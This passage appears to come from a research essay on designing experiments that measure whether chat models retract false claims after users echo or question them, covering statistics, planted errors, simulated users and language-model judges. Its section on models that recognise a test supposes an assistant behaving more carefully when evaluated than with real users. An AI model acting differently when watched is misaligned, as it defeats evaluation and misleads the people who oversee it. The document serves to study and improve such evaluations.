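In the experiment where the user withdrew one reason for choosing a candidate, Park and colleagues found that OLMo-3 7B kept 0.2% of the choices it should have kept, while Qwen3-32B kept 97.8%. A test with only cases where the answer should change could not have shown this difference.

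The difference between the rates gives equal weight to the two kinds of error. Model A retracts 20 more false claims than model B and 25 more true ones. Model A would be the better choice if leaving a false claim in place did more than 1.25 times as much harm as withdrawing a true one, which is plausible in medicine.

Unlike ordinary conversation, the test also contains as many false claims as true ones. If 50 claims in 1,000 were false and the same rates applied, model A would retract 30 of the false claims and 285 of the true ones. Model B would retract 20 and about 48. Model A would therefore correct ten more false claims but wrongly retract about 237 more true ones, so it would be the better choice only if leaving a false claim in place were at least about 24 times as harmful as retracting a true one. Both models would retract fewer claims in practice, because users question only some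 of them, but model B would probably still be preferable.

A 5-point lead is also too small to rely on with 100 conversations of each kind, because the standard error of the gap between the two models is about 8.6 points if the conversations are independent. An experimenter would need roughly 2,300 conversations of each kind per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 5-point gap.

The same pair of rates can measure the effect of an echo. Suppose model A's figures come from conversations in which the user moved on, and that after an echo the model retracts 45 false claims and 15 true ones. The difference is still 30 points, so the echo has made the model less likely to retract any claim, but no worse at telling which are false. If the model instead retracts 45 false claims and still 30 true ones, the difference has fallen to 15 points, and the echo has reduced retractions only of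 false claims. Both results would support the lock-in argument, but the second is more worrying.

### Whether planted mistakes behave like real ones

An experimenter can write "1665" into the assistant's turn so that every model faces the same mistake. But a model may be much more likely to notice an error it would never have made. Tsui's results suggested this, since models caught far fewer of their own natural mistakes than of the planted ones.

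Qiu and colleagues checked whether models that did well on planted errors also did well on natural ones. For English factual texts, the correlation in accuracy across 14 models was 0.95. For agent records it was only 0.17, although the correlation for the share of flawed records detected was 0.87. Planted errors may therefore be a fair substitute for natural ones in single passages but a poor one in longer interactions, where the later turns also have to look natural. People who inspected samples of the agent records judged 92% of the English alterations and 84% of the Chinese ones valid.

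The best remedy is to run the experiment both ways. For the natural version, the experimenter would ask a model many questions and continue the conversations in which it answered wrongly. It would help to record which of those questions the model answers correctly in a new chat, because it could correct only those mistakes from memory. The natural version has a weakness too, because each model makes different mistakes, which makes comparisons between models less exact.

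### Simulated users

A language model playing the user can bias the results in either direction. Many chat models are agreeable, so a simulated user may accept claims that a person would question. In Biswas and Lin's logs, people checked or challenged more than a quarter of the answers. A simulated user may also know that the fire was in 1666 and accidentally reveal the date.

To avoid both problems in the turns that matter, the experimenter can script the user's reaction to the claim and the later evidence, and let a language model write only the turns in between. A program should then check that none of the generated turns mentions the right answer.

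But the scripts need varied wording. Huang and colleagues found that fixed tests relied on a few stock challenges, such as "But isn't it...?" and "Really?", while their automatic search found others. In the pattern it found against one small Mistral model, which is relevant to echoes, the simulated user partly acknowledged the model's answer, then gave a different answer in the same format. An experiment that used only "Right" and "Are you sure?" could miss such effects.

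### Judges who miss a silent switch

A language model will probably have to do most of the judging when there are thousands of conversations to score. *SKG-Eval* (2026) objects to language-model judges in general because their verdicts don't show whether they kept track of the earlier turns. A judge that read only the last answer could miss a silent switch, because that answer is correct.

*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, May 2026) partly answers the objection by testing the judges. It shows a judge two conversations about the same document, one of which has a single flaw in one turn. The judge must identify the better conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw, and gets credit only if all three are right.

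The 21 judges' ratings, on a scale like the one used for chess players, ranged from 762 for the small open model gpt-oss-20b to 1,959 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A gap of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten, so Gemini's odds of getting everything right on any given pair were about 1,000 times those of gpt-oss-20b. Weaker judges tended to default to the label "evasion", which the weakest overused by 41.6 percentage points.

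Judges also did better on material from their own model. GPT-5.5 ranked second on conversations it had written and checked itself. When Tang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 write the conversations instead, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third. Rewriting the instructions did little for a weak judge, since none of four revised prompts made Opus 4.7 as accurate as its predecessor, Opus 4.6. It therefore seems wise to test several models before choosing a judge, and to avoid one that also wrote the conversations.

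RankJudge has no flaw category for silent switches. The closest is self-contradiction, in which a later turn contradicts an earlier correct claim. In a silent switch, the earlier claim was false and the later turn is right, so a judge looking for inaccuracies has less reason to flag the later turn.

Experimenters could test a judge by taking a conversation that contains a false date and writing three endings, in which the assistant openly corrects the date, switches to the correct date without comment, or keeps the false one. A judge that can't reliably tell the first two apart shouldn't score the experiment. For facts as simple as a year, a program can help by listing the date used in each assistant turn. If the date changed from 1665 to 1666, the judge would only have to decide whether the assistant had acknowledged the change.

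People should also check the labels. Tang and colleagues reviewed 120 pairs that had passed their automatic checks and found that 17 were mislabelled or ambiguous. An error rate that high could easily hide a 5-point difference between two models.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may be more careful when a conversation looks like a test. An assistant that would normally not correct 1665 might do so if the mistake seems planted or the user's replies sound scripted. This would raise the retraction rate in every condition and could shrink the difference between an echo and a neutral reply.

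The conversations with true claims help detect a model that treats a colleague's doubt about a date as a sign of a trick. Such a model will withdraw true claims along with false ones, which will raise its over-correction rate. These conversations can't detect a model that recognises the test and responds by looking everything up, because it will do well on both kinds of conversation. That model may still behave differently with real users.

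More natural conversations would make the test harder for models to recognise. Hy-MultiTurn sets the right answers and the scoring first, then adds from five to more than forty turns on unrelated subjects. An experiment on echoes could do the same. Experimenters could also ask a separate model to sort the test conversations from real ones. If it can easily tell them apart, the models under test probably can too.

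The strongest check is to look for the same pattern in ordinary use. With users' permission, a developer could search its logs for false claims that the assistant later had reason to doubt, and compare how often the assistant retracted them after users had repeated the claim and after they had moved on. Users would have chosen their own replies, so those who repeated a claim may differ in other ways from those who didn't. But these conversations would not be tests, so a result that appeared both there and in the controlled experiment would be hard to attribute to either differences between users or the model behaving differently when tested.
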